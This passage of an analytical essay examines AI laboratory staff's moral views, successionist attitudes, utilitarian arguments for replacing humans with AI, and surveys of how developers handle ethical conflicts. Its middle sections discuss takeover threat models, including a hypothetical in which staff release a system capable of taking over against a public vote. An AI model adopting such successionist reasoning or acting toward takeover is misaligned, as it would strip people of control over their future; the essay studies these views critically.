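Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) measured moral views more systematically in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Their company, AE Studio, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on LessWrong, an online forum long concerned with AI risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each had at least one employee among the respondents, but others came from universities and small research groups. The survey used a version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire that groups answers into three factors instead of five. Respondents scored low on traditionalism, which covers loyalty and respect for authority, and high on compassion. Their scores on liberty were spread around the middle of the scale.

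A utilitarian would probably produce this profile, but so would an ordinary American liberal, and this version of the questionnaire is no better than the usual one at telling them apart. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which is hard to reconcile with eagerness to hand control of the world to machines. However, the sample leaves out nearly everyone at the laboratories who works on making models more capable, and they may see things differently.

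Another result from this survey is a reason to be wary of any insider's estimate, including Critch's. Berg and colleagues asked respondents for their own opinions and for their guesses about what the alignment community thought. Respondents guessed well which lines of research their colleagues favoured, but they were wrong about some important things. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, within five years, but they believed that their colleagues did. They also wrongly guessed that the community saw safety research and work on capabilities as incompatible.

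### What staff say in private

People who would welcome human replacement have reason to keep quiet about it. The commentary mentions an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, who defended such views online and soon announced that he had lost his job over the posts. Confidential interviews might therefore reveal more than public statements or workplace surveys.

The journalist Jasmine Sun has had many off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier laboratories, some of them friends and some strangers, about their broad views on AI (80,000 Hours, 2026, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*). Each lasted about an hour. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, almost all of them said they had no idea. They expected mass job losses within a few years, whatever their politics and whatever they thought would happen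 later.

Many of Sun's interviewees kept building AI because they thought cures for all diseases and enormous material wealth would justify the harm done along the way. Many also believed that someone would build superintelligence regardless, so it was better to be at the front, where they could influence the result. The commentator Goedecke describes a more urgent version of this belief, in which the first laboratory to succeed will be able to stop all the others, so a researcher who trusts his own laboratory has to hurry. Some of Sun's interviewees also wanted to secure a financial stake for themselves and their families, in case everyone else ended up in what people in the industry call a permanent underclass.

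None of these motives requires unusual values. The financial one is evidence against the commentary, which complains that utilitarians struggle to justify putting their own children first. A researcher who stays in the job for her family's sake is putting her own children first.

Sun did meet people who were indifferent to whether humans stay in charge, or who preferred that they didn't. At a conference, one man told her he worried less about what AI would do to humans than about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still running things. Another said he was more interested in what AI systems would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. Sun described both men as influential in the AI community but did not say that either worked at a laboratory. She calls these views "successionist-lite" and finds them worrying, but she does not think they are common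 in the laboratories. As she understood them, such people think that the more intelligent species deserves more, or find its future more interesting, and neither idea is utilitarian.

Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, has a similar impression. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he said that the few people who believe AI should supplant humans hold positions of great influence. Google co-founder Larry Page may have been one of them. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that at a birthday party in 2015, Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

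None of these sources is a representative survey of frontier-laboratory staff. Sun and Lanier are both well placed to notice how common such views are, and both say the views are not widespread, so it is reasonable to think successionists are a minority. But there is no sound basis for estimating their percentage, and even less for saying how many are utilitarians.

### Whether a minority could matter

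A small group can still be dangerous if its members can act alone. Suppose 1% of a laboratory's staff are successionists, spread at random. A team of 20 would then have an 18% chance of including at least one. At 10%, the chance would be 88%. But if the team decides by majority vote, the chance that successionists control it is less than one in a million even at 10%. Critch's uncertainty about the numbers therefore matters less than whether one engineer can copy a model or switch off a safeguard without anyone else's agreement.

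It is optimistic to assume that these beliefs are spread randomly among staff, because leaders' beliefs have more influence. Sun's example is Amodei, whose personal opposition to selling to authoritarian governments became company policy. A successionist chief executive would therefore be a much more serious problem than a successionist engineer.

In 2024 Critch put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction at about 85%. He attributed 35 percentage points of this to losing control of one of the first very capable systems, and the other 50 to a gradual process in which industries that serve machines, such as mining and construction, grow and those that serve people, such as healthcare and farming, shrink as a result. He expected between 1% and 10% of humanity to tolerate this process and gain economic power as it went on. Nobody would have to seize control, and these successionists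 could cooperate without discussing their different motives.

A reader commenting on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the LessWrong copy of the post, objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. On this view, they could stop the process if they agreed that it was happening and knew which policies would work, so the main obstacle is a lack of agreement about the facts, not a lack of people who care. This seems right as long as the majority notices in time. But if the objection is right, the danger comes mostly from ordinary people who misread the situation, and a laboratory could contribute to it even if it employed no successionists.

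### From wellbeing to replacement

The commentary is more convincing about what total utilitarianism implies. Suppose 10 billion people enjoy one unit of wellbeing each, and the same resources could instead support 100 billion AI systems enjoying five units each. The totals are 10 billion and 500 billion units, so the theory ranks the outcome with the AI systems higher. Philosophers have long argued against utilitarianism with a similar case, in which a "utility monster" turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that, under utilitarianism, everyone else should give it everything they have.

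The conclusion depends on whether AI systems can feel anything, which no one has conclusively proved. If the chance were 1%, the expected wellbeing of the AI systems in this example would be 5 billion units, and the theory would favour the humans. It would stop favouring them at 2%. A larger AI population would lower that threshold, so the theory favours humanity only if AI consciousness is very unlikely or the possible number of AI systems is modest.

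A utilitarian could also let both humans and AI systems exist. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, describes a compromise that gives AI systems 99.99% of all resources and humans the remaining 0.01%. If wellbeing rises in proportion to resources, keeping humanity alive would reduce total wellbeing by at most 0.01%. Someone with even a slight doubt about utilitarianism, or about whether AI systems are conscious, would have good reason to accept such a small loss.

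The commentary replies that nobody can control the future so precisely, and that the real choice may be between two gambles. Suppose that keeping humans in charge guarantees their survival but achieves only 10% of the wellbeing the future could contain. Handing control to AI systems has a 50% chance of achieving all of it, with humans still alive, and a 50% chance of killing everyone and leaving nothing of value. The expected result of handing over control is 50% of the possible total, so a total utilitarian should do it and accept an even chance of human extinction, a conclusion that would appall most people. This is the commentary's best argument, but the result depends on the invented figures. If a future under human control could achieve 60% of the total, the same utilitarian should keep humans in charge.

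Similar arithmetic can make utilitarians unusually cautious. If a good future could last a billion years, delaying AI by ten years would lose one part in a hundred million of it. Reducing the chance of losing that whole future by one percentage point would gain a million times as much as the delay loses. A utilitarian who thinks uncontrolled AI would leave nothing of value should therefore be among the keenest supporters of a slowdown.

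Concern for distant generations can be a reason to wait for advanced AI, but people who care only about those now alive may be more impatient. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If advanced AI would quickly end nearly all these deaths, someone who wanted to save as many living people as possible could accept up to about 0.75 percentage points of extra extinction risk to get it a year sooner. That assumption is extremely optimistic, but some of the people Sun interviewed were hoping for something close to it. A conventional wish to save one's parents or oneself can therefore be a reason to race.

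Utilitarians disagree about how good the successors' lives would be. If even an uncontrolled AI would probably go on to create a happy civilisation, human extinction would still mean the deaths of eight billion people, but not the loss of everything valuable in the future, and the argument for delay would be much weaker. A utilitarian who expects the successors to feel nothing would still count extinction as the loss of all that future value.

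### Whether believers would act on it

The commentary describes a hypothetical public vote to limit the power of AI systems and keep humans in control. In this scenario, utilitarians who thought these limits would waste most of the future's potential might release a system capable of taking over. As evidence, the commentary cites two writers connected with Forethought, an AI research organisation. One of them, Tom Davidson, wrote that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, but he was comparing AI control with rule by a single person, not with democracy.

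The other, Matthew Adelstein, argued for handing control to philosophically reflective AI systems. The essay appears to be *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), which recommends letting AI make most high-stakes decisions, but only once the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. One can object strongly to that proposal, but it is an attempt to persuade people in public, while the commentary's scenario is about defying them in secret.

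Utilitarians also have reasons of their own to respect such a vote. Anyone who overrode it would have to be right about AI consciousness, the system's values and how the public would otherwise use its power. People who feel sure they know better than everyone else are often wrong, and here a mistake could be permanent. A utilitarian who takes this seriously will expect better results from keeping promises and obeying the law than from calculating the consequences each time. But because she follows these rules for their results, she may break them when she thinks the stakes are high enough, which is the situation the commentary warns about.

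Moral uncertainty, meaning doubt about which moral theory is correct, may not restrain a developer from favouring the replacement of humans by AI either. Suppose she gives utilitarianism a 30% chance of being right and conventional morality 70%. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she rejects replacement. But she may instead multiply each theory's probability by the value it assigns to replacement, then add the results. If utilitarianism values replacement at plus one million and conventional morality at minus one thousand, the total is 0.3 × 1,000,000 − 0.7 × 1,000 = 299,300, and she favours replacement although she thinks utilitarianism is probably false. She could avoid this by giving each theory a limited share of influence, like parties in a parliament, which would tend to produce compromises. Laboratory staff's doubts about ethics are therefore little help in predicting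 what they would do unless one also knows how they handle those doubts.

Their choice of work is better evidence. By the commentary's own account, the effective altruists in the laboratories are concentrated in alignment, where one would expect to find people who cared about everyone's welfare and feared a catastrophe. Critch began working on the problem of controlling AI in 2012. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential AI safety paper with Amodei in 2016, has joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team because he now sees a meaningful risk of losing control of AI very soon. But alignment staff also help decide which values AI systems learn, so any of them who favoured replacement would be in a good position to bring it about.

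The commentary calls on the American government to block the influence of utilitarians in AI companies once AI can do more of the research. In the meantime, it recommends training AI systems on a theory called Eigenism, under which people care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. This would rule out sacrificing humanity for unknown machines. But if developers adopted the same outlook, the race between laboratories could get worse. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a fully impartial developer slows down, but one who feels little connection to a competitor in another country may give that competitor's payoff less than the one-third weight needed to slow down, and so keep racing.

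## What developers do when their work conflicts with their values

Most developers build what an employer or client tells them to build, whether or not it fits their values. One software engineer was working on a program that checked whether houses qualified for insurance, and the client wanted it to round down the houses' map coordinates. He had lost belongings in a flood, and he saw that the rounding would wrongly deny some people cover. He suggested that the program mark houses close to a boundary for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

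His story comes from *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. An objection like his can end at several points. A developer may not notice the problem, may not think it is his business, or may keep quiet about it. If he speaks up, his managers may ignore him, and he must then do the work, refuse it or leave. Research on these steps mostly covers students, software engineers or engineers of all kinds, and none of the surveys below covers frontier-laboratory staff separately.

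### Noticing a problem

Estimates of how many people encounter ethical problems at work vary widely. In *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, Goldenkoff and Cech describe a survey of over 500 American engineers, just over a quarter of whom had faced a concerning ethical situation at work. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners in many countries. Of these, 123 (57%) said their organisation's software raised ethical concerns, though only 18 said it had several ethical issues.

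The wording probably accounts for much of the difference. Olson and colleagues defined an ethical concern as anything about the software that might harm users or society, and they showed respondents a list of examples. Someone whose company had neglected blind users would therefore count as having an ethical concern, while an engineer who hadn't seen such a list might think only of fraud or physical danger.

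Neither survey includes ethical problems that respondents didn't recognise as ethical. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), an interview study of 40 developers, found that they often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. A programmer who had never been through a flood might have rounded a coordinate without considering the ethics, because rounding looks like arithmetic.

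Ethics training seems to help engineers notice ethical issues. In the survey that Goldenkoff and Cech describe, engineers who had studied ethics and public welfare in their education were 30% more likely than others to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have done something about one. If both figures refer to all the engineers, and nobody acts on an issue without noticing it, then among those who had noticed one, the trained engineers were only about 17% more likely to act (1.52 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.17). More than half of the apparent benefit would then come from noticing issues rather than from being more ready to act on them.

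Even that benefit is uncertain, because engineers who already care about the public may be more likely to take such classes, or to remember them years later. *Learning to prioritize the public good*, which appears to analyse the same survey, found that training at work or through professional societies made comparatively little difference. Nearly a third of engineers said they had never had any.

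### Deciding whose business it is

A developer who sees a problem may still think it is somebody else's responsibility. In *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*, Cech and Finelli asked 120 American engineers to imagine that a supervisor had falsified data about a phone camera. In one version the camera contained toxic materials, and in another it failed to recognise some skin tones. Engineers who had studied their duties to the public were less likely to call the matter irrelevant to their technical work, or to expect colleagues to lose respect for them if they reported it.

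Some developers excuse themselves by saying that their job is purely technical and that other people must answer for what the product does. Roberts and Zarrin (2025) heard this excuse in their interviews for *From Values to Frameworks* with eleven people who develop, market or sell agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals with little human supervision. They asked about dilemmas involving AI in manufacturing, such as a scheduling system that treats some groups of workers worse than others. Most interviewees rarely appealed to ethical values, and many reasoned from the law, company policy or the customer's right to choose. A software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" But a product manager said that something can be wrong without being illegal, so a commercial job does not force people to reason this way.

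The excuse has some merit for a note-taking program like OneNote, because its makers cannot foresee all its uses. Customers also usually know their own business better than a supplier does, and nobody elected software engineers to overrule them. The excuse is much weaker when the harm comes from using a product as intended. The insurance program would have wrongly turned people away even if the insurer had followed the instructions exactly. The excuse also weakens as AI systems make more decisions themselves, because the user then decides less and the developer's choices matter more.

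According to Cech and Finelli, many engineering societies used to put the interests of employers and clients first in their codes of ethics, but most modern codes put public welfare first. Under the code of the IEEE, a large professional body for electrical and computer engineers, members must also promptly disclose dangers to the public. Students may still learn the older attitude. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, Cech (2014) followed engineering students at four American colleges and argued that their interest in public welfare may decline during their studies.

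Two thirds of the AI researchers in the London survey said that the creators of AI systems should answer for the systems' effects. A researcher can easily agree with that principle and still think their own small component is harmless.

### Speaking up and being heard

Most practitioners who see a problem say they mention it to someone. Olson and colleagues asked those who had reported concerns what happened next, though not everyone answered every question.

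| Experience of practitioners who saw ethical concerns | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely or never told senior colleagues their view | 23 of 122 | 19% |
| Rarely or never had the ability to intervene | 30 of 121 | 25% |
| Rarely or never influenced the final product by speaking up | 31 of 116 | 27% |
| Did not feel that their opinions were valued | 48 of 123 | 39% |

Few of these objections ended in silence, and more met indifference. People who often spoke up were more likely to say they had changed the product. This may be because persistence works, or because people stop speaking up when nobody listens. The answers cover everything a person had seen at one employer, so they don't show what happened to any single complaint, and people may overrate their own influence.

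The sample may also make the companies that build most advanced AI look more receptive than they are. A third of respondents lived in Africa, and the two largest groups were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones. Women and Black respondents were more likely than men and white respondents to feel that their opinions were valued. In a mostly male workforce in California or London, the share who feel ignored could well be higher than 39%.

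Whether managers listen depends heavily on what a fix would cost them. The engineer who resigned over flood insurance had the opposite experience when he found an apparent error in software that simulated construction cranes. After several well-publicised crane accidents, everyone was anxious to get the simulations right, and the company launched a large investigation, which traced the fault to a data entry mistake. He was equally conscientious both times. A crane collapse would have been a disaster for the company, whereas the client lost nothing when a household could not get insurance.

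Widder and colleagues found that the broader a concern was, the harder it was to resolve. Fixing a bug usually suits everyone, but objecting to a feature means disagreeing with whoever asked for it, and managers can't satisfy an objection to the whole business without closing it. An engineer at a payday lender said that raising his concern would have meant asking the founders to shut the company down.

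Even a manager who shares an engineer's concern may refuse to spend money on it. Another engineer's boss wanted an app to track employees' locations at all times, even though most of them would install it on their own phones. The engineer proposed turning tracking off whenever employees left the work site. His boss agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings but rejected the change as too much work.

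Some developers object to a project on moral grounds but give their managers commercial reasons. One machine-learning researcher worried that a system for identifying faces would be biased and useful for surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small to build it, and persuaded them to settle for software that only checks whether two photographs show the same person. This worked because the safer product was also cheaper. The same tactic is of little use when safety costs more, as it often does under a deadline. In the survey by Olson and colleagues, 22 practitioners said that meeting release dates came first at their company, and 14 of them said this interfered with attention to ethical issues.

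### Refusing the work

In the same survey, 68 of 181 practitioners (38%) said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The questions did not cover whether they complied.

In *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2026) asked developers what they would do in such a conflict, though only as a hypothetical. A polling firm surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley for the study in mid-2024. Over half said they had "ever felt regret about the social impact of a project" at their current company. They were then asked what they would do if they "felt pressure to restrict certain human freedoms or liberties" in their work, for example by "being asked to create a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens". 74% said they would still implement it, and 26% said they would refuse or take the issue to someone more senior.

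IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reported this as most engineers confessing that they would turn a blind eye. The answers do not support so strong a claim. Many ordinary security features, such as door cameras and login records, could be used to watch citizens, and some developers may have pictured one that they would build with a clear conscience. One possible answer was "I would do it without significant objection", which suggests that others in the 74% would have objected and then done the work. The 26% would include someone who takes a complaint to a director, loses the argument and builds the feature anyway.

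The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and people often like to think they would be brave, so the true share who would refuse may be lower than the survey suggests. In a real case, though, colleagues, legal advice and visible victims could change a person's mind in either direction. The sample was not random, and Miklian and Hoelscher did not ask people in other occupations. Nurses, accountants or civil servants might give similar answers, so the 74% is not evidence that developers are more obedient than other employees.

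In the international survey, about four in five of the concerned practitioners told senior colleagues about their concerns at least some of the time, while only a quarter of those in the Californian survey would refuse or escalate. Both results can be true because telling a boss that something seems wrong is much easier than declining to do it. Most objections are probably raised in conversation but don't lead to a refusal.

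Some developers find a way between obeying and refusing. One of the engineers surveyed by Widder and colleagues was told to write software that would get past spam filters, and he deliberately did it badly. Another only pretended to have finished a task. Several moved to different projects, which is easier for senior staff at companies with plenty of other work. One company had a rule that nobody had to work on software for military use. Because a rushed update could endanger patients, an engineer on hospital software told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered the update. People volunteered for this study because they had a concern to report, so it shows the range of developers' responses but not how common each one is.

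Resignation had mixed results. One contractor heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left, while another developer found that the company had hired someone else.

### Why people go along with it

Engineers in the same study spoke most plainly about money as an obstacle to acting on their concerns. They mentioned children, high prices and medical conditions, and one could act on his concern partly because his father had died and left him life insurance. A visa tied to a job adds to the pressure. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers on American H-1B visas who lose their jobs must find another very quickly or leave the country, so they take whatever is available. Another interviewee, who worked in international aid, raised a concern, and his director told him that his career in that small field was more or less over.

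High pay can have the same effect as hardship. Andrew Duca, the founder of a software company, told IT Brew that people who earn seven figures will overlook a lot. Shares make the cost of leaving especially clear. If a laboratory promises an engineer shares worth $2 million and hands over a quarter each year, she gives up $1.5 million by resigning after one year. Her shares also give her a reason to hope the product is safe, which may affect how closely she looks for evidence that it isn't. None of these studies measured the effect of shares on conduct, so this is a plausible guess.

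One study shows that pay influences students' job decisions even before they have a salary to lose. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six considerations in choosing a job. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among those who had applied to a company whose conduct seemed to conflict with their stated concerns, only 55% said that seeing examples of that conduct made them less likely to apply.

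Applying for a job is a real act, unlike answering a question about an imaginary request, but it is a small one, and some of these students might later turn down an offer. Nearly half had no conflict to resolve because they were not concerned about military use of their work, and some said it would be an honour to serve their country. The Canadians tended to explain their choices by their desperate need for a job, and the Americans by salary and career prospects. Savings or a stronger job market would make it easier for someone who fears unemployment to act on their values, but would do little for someone who is drawn by a high salary.

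Many people also separate their actions from their moral standards so that they can avoid guilt and keep thinking well of themselves, which the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement. They may find a noble purpose for the act, shift responsibility to somebody else, or play down the harm. One student gave two reasons for not being concerned about companies that invade people's privacy: the companies do it to millions of others too, and the student had nothing to hide. Abdalla and colleagues put the explanations of 18% of respondents in this category, more than in any other.

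Outsiders have difficulty telling moral disengagement from an honest mistake. The student may sincerely believe that mass data collection is harmless, in which case she is mistaken rather than disengaged. There would be stronger evidence of disengagement if she objected to the same practice at a company she disliked, or became less critical of it just as a job offer arrived. The survey did not test for either. Similar doubts apply to students who said that somebody else would take the job if they did not, which can be either an excuse or a serious argument.

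People may also keep quiet because they think they are alone. While 22% of the students were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, they guessed that only 1% of their field felt the same way. On military work, 30% were concerned or strongly concerned, but they guessed that only 17% of their field was. The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed misjudged their colleagues in a similar way. If each objector believes that nobody else minds, each will expect little support and stay silent, which reinforces the others' belief.

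### Who joins and who stays

When people leave over their principles, objectors become a smaller share of the workforce even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30% of a laboratory's recruits would object to some of its work. Objectors stay for five years on average, and everyone else stays for ten. For every 100 recruits, the laboratory gets 30 × 5 = 150 years of work from objectors and 70 × 10 = 700 from the others, so in the long run objectors make up 150 ÷ 850, or about 18%, of its staff. If the laboratory's reputation puts off potential recruits who would object, and only 20% of new recruits are objectors, the share falls to 11%.

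There is some evidence that both kinds of selection happen. Cech and Finelli cite an earlier survey in which 7% of professional engineers said that an ethical dilemma was the main reason they had left a previous job. Sarder and Fiesler (2022) cite reports of students turning down offers from technology companies on ethical grounds. They also quote Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, who said that the company's difficulty in hiring left projects understaffed, which caused scandals that made hiring even harder. One engineer interviewed by Widder and colleagues considered moving to another state because so many of the jobs near him involved defence contracts.

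Among the Silicon Valley developers, those in social media and advertising technology were the most willing to build potentially harmful features, while those in education and business software were more likely to say they would resist. Selection might also explain this pattern, since people who dislike manipulating users may avoid social media companies. But years of working there could weaken someone's resistance too, and a one-time survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

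Surveys of current staff miss people who have already left. Miklian and Hoelscher asked about regret only over projects at the developer's current company, so someone who had quit her last job in disgust and was happy in the new one would have answered no. Some of those who stay agree with the work, but others would leave if they didn't need the job to keep a visa, pay a mortgage or vest their shares.

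Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A laboratory known for caution may attract people who worry about AI, as Amodei says Anthropic does, and some of them stay because they hope to make it safer. The same laboratory may therefore gain people who fear a catastrophe and lose people who object to building AI at all.

Where objectors become rarer, those who remain find it harder to speak up, because they are less likely to have a possible ally on their team. If objectors make up 30% of staff and teams of ten are chosen at random, a team has an 85% chance of including at least two of them. If they make up 11%, the chance is about 31%.

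## Individual reasons for taking part, and what happens when everyone acts on them

Some students in the job-search survey used a form of the replaceability argument, the claim that taking part in harmful work makes no difference because someone else would do it. People also use this argument to justify founding AI companies.

### The replaceability argument

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 essay, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons, although he admits it would be better if his country did no such research. His defence has five steps:

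1. It would be better if nobody did this work.
2. If I refuse, someone else will do it just as well and just as soon.
3. So the outcome will be the same whether or not I refuse.
4. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
5. So it is not wrong for me to do the work.

Many AI developers would reject step 1, because they think their work does more good than harm. The argument is for those who have doubts about the work but stay anyway. Step 2 is a factual claim about other people, and step 4 is a moral claim that many would dispute.

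Glover points out that someone can always be found to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber, so the same reasoning would excuse almost anything. Most people conclude that the reasoning must be wrong somewhere. He thinks it is surprisingly hard to say where, at least for people who, like him, judge acts by their consequences. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay, summarises his position as being that an act that makes no difference is not wrong, but that such acts are rarer than they seem.

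When a biologist justifies taking a weapons job by saying that someone equally qualified would otherwise do it, a common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thinks this reply fails. The result would be terrible if every biologist worked on weapons, but the biologist is only proposing that others accept such work under the same condition. With that condition included, asking what would happen if everyone accepted tends to give the same answer as asking what would happen if he alone did. Leaving out what others will do can be dangerous, because a country that disarms on the grounds that it would be best if all countries did may be destroyed if it is the only one.

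### How many refusals it takes

If a laboratory has 20 posts and 100 equally able candidates, 80 candidates can refuse and the laboratory can still fill every post. Each refusal after the 80th leaves one more post empty, so most refusals achieve nothing and a few have their full effect. Glover calls a sharp boundary like this an absolute threshold. Elections have one too, since a single vote changes the result only if it makes or breaks a tie.

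A candidate seldom knows how many others will refuse, so she has to estimate her chance of being pivotal, meaning that her choice alone decides whether a post stays empty. If she thinks every number of other refusals from 0 to 99 is equally likely, her chance is 20%, because her refusal matters in the 20 cases where at least 80 others refuse. But if she thinks each of the others has a 30% chance of refusing, independently, she should expect about 30 refusals, and her chance is practically zero.

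People do not always refuse independently, though. A scandal or a colleague's public resignation can give many candidates the same reason to refuse at once, which makes the laboratory more likely to run short of staff. Frances Haugen's account of Facebook's hiring problems may be an example.

### Replacements and side effects

Step 2 is less plausible when candidates differ in ability. Suppose the best of 100 candidates would do 100 units of work a year, the second-best 99, and so on down to 1, and the laboratory hires the top 20. If the best candidate refuses, the laboratory hires the 21st, who does 80 units, and its yearly output falls from 1,810 units to 1,790, about 1%. If the 20th refuses, it loses only one unit. This excuse is therefore weaker for leading researchers than for average ones. A company that pays someone millions of dollars a year presumably does not think the next candidate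 would be just as good.

The candidate who loses the post to her may join a rival laboratory. If he does, her decision to accept has added one person to the field, even if the laboratory that hired her would have done equally well with him.

A person may have reason to accept a job at an AI laboratory because whoever would take it instead could have different values. If a careful engineer turns down a job that the laboratory would fill anyway, it may go to someone who ignores warning signs, and her refusal could make the product more dangerous.

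Glover thinks the best reply to the weapons scientist points to the side effects of his choice. If he refuses, he can look for more useful research, which the other candidates might not bother to do. His refusal may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues who know him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Such small effects sometimes encourage more of the same, which Glover calls a spiral. In a run on a currency, for example, each person who sells makes others more anxious to sell. Nobody can say in advance whether refusals would start a spiral in a profession, or how many it would take.

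The job may also change the person who takes it. Glover imagines the scientist working as slowly as he can without being fired, much like the engineer who deliberately wrote bad software to get past spam filters. Someone who deceives his employer every day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere, and may come to despise himself. Still, Glover admits that these side effects may not justify refusing the job if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and has almost no chance of other work.

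Other people reject step 4 and refuse to do the work whatever the outcome. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's declaration that lies may come to dominate the world, but not with his help. Glover objects that one person's refusal to take part in wrongdoing may leave others worse off. He adds that we can admire someone's character and still think they made the wrong choice.

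### Judging acts as part of a set

Derek Parfit, also a British philosopher, rejected step 4 but still held that consequences matter. In "Five mistakes in moral mathematics", a chapter of his book Reasons and Persons, he imagined two people shooting a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other does, neither shooter changes the outcome, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

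This principle would apply to the 20 people who take the laboratory's posts, if their work is harmful. Each can say that a replacement was available, but the work gets done only because enough people accept the posts. Deciding exactly who belongs to the set is harder. Parfit restricts it to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders. In the laboratory example, any 81 of the 100 candidates could have left a post empty by refusing, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit recognised that cases with more people than necessary need a further principle, which considers what each person knows and what they expect the others to do.

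Parfit also thought it was sometimes right to take account of what others would do. If four people are about to rescue a hundred trapped miners and need no help, a fifth should go and save ten other people instead. In another example, a man has been given a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A rescuer can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man at once, without pain. Parfit thought the rescuer would be right to do it, because the man is about to die anyway. He held only the poisoner responsible for the death, since the rescuer would have acted differently if there had been no poison.

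A founder who builds dangerous AI because others will build it anyway is claiming to be like the rescuer, while her critics think she is more like one of the two people who fired. She has a better claim to be reacting to a danger that other people created if she would stop once they stopped, but if she would carry on regardless, she is one of the people creating it.

### The careful party at the front

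Many of the lab researchers Jasmine Sun interviewed went further than the replaceability argument and hoped to influence the outcome by being at the front of the race. Their argument needs more evidence because it claims that joining improves the outcome, not merely that it does no harm. It holds only if the newcomer is more careful than the others and has enough influence to outweigh any extra speed it adds.

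In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company that wanted to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders argued that freedom from financial obligations would help them concentrate on AI's effect on people. According to Nonprofit Quarterly (2015), the founders also wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage it.

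The founders hoped that this purpose would attract the best people in the field. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) named Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning expert at Google, among the first staff, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel among the backers. If these researchers would otherwise have built the same systems for a company with shareholders, moving them to a non-profit could have made the field safer without speeding it up much.

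Founders' intentions may not last. The press release that Conn (2015) reposted in *OpenAI Announced* promised to spread AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website, the same sentence now ends "as possible", without "safely". One edited sentence proves little about anyone's motives, but the company also now needs financial returns, which it once did not, and competes for customers and investors.

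Anthropic's founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Dario Amodei's claim that a careful company can raise its rivals' standards is one argument for having such a company. Another is that a leading laboratory can study safety problems in the most capable models before outsiders have access to them. Amodei made his claim in 2026, so it is better evidence of how Anthropic justifies itself now than of why its founders left OpenAI.

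Critics reply that each careful newcomer is also one more competitor. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, describes how an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger might reason. He might think that if he leaves, OpenAI will probably destroy the world anyway, and that if OpenAI closes, Google will. If he stays, he at least earns a large salary. When everyone reasons this way, they bring about the disaster that each thought inevitable. Musk gave a similar reason in June 2025. He said he had dragged his feet on AI for years before realising that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

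The supplement treats such reasoning as only part of the explanation, and gives more weight to optimism and to people getting used to extreme risks. It claims that people who really understood the threat did not start AI companies, and that those who started them had convinced themselves that everything would be fine. Yet shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The critics suspect that many people who talked this way had not absorbed what it meant. This is hard to test, because the critics infer it partly from the decision to start a company, which is what they want to explain.

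*If Anyone Builds It* notes that some researchers now justify their work by saying China would otherwise build the technology first, but that people did not give this reason when OpenAI began. A reason adopted later cannot explain why someone started the work, though it can be a good reason to continue.

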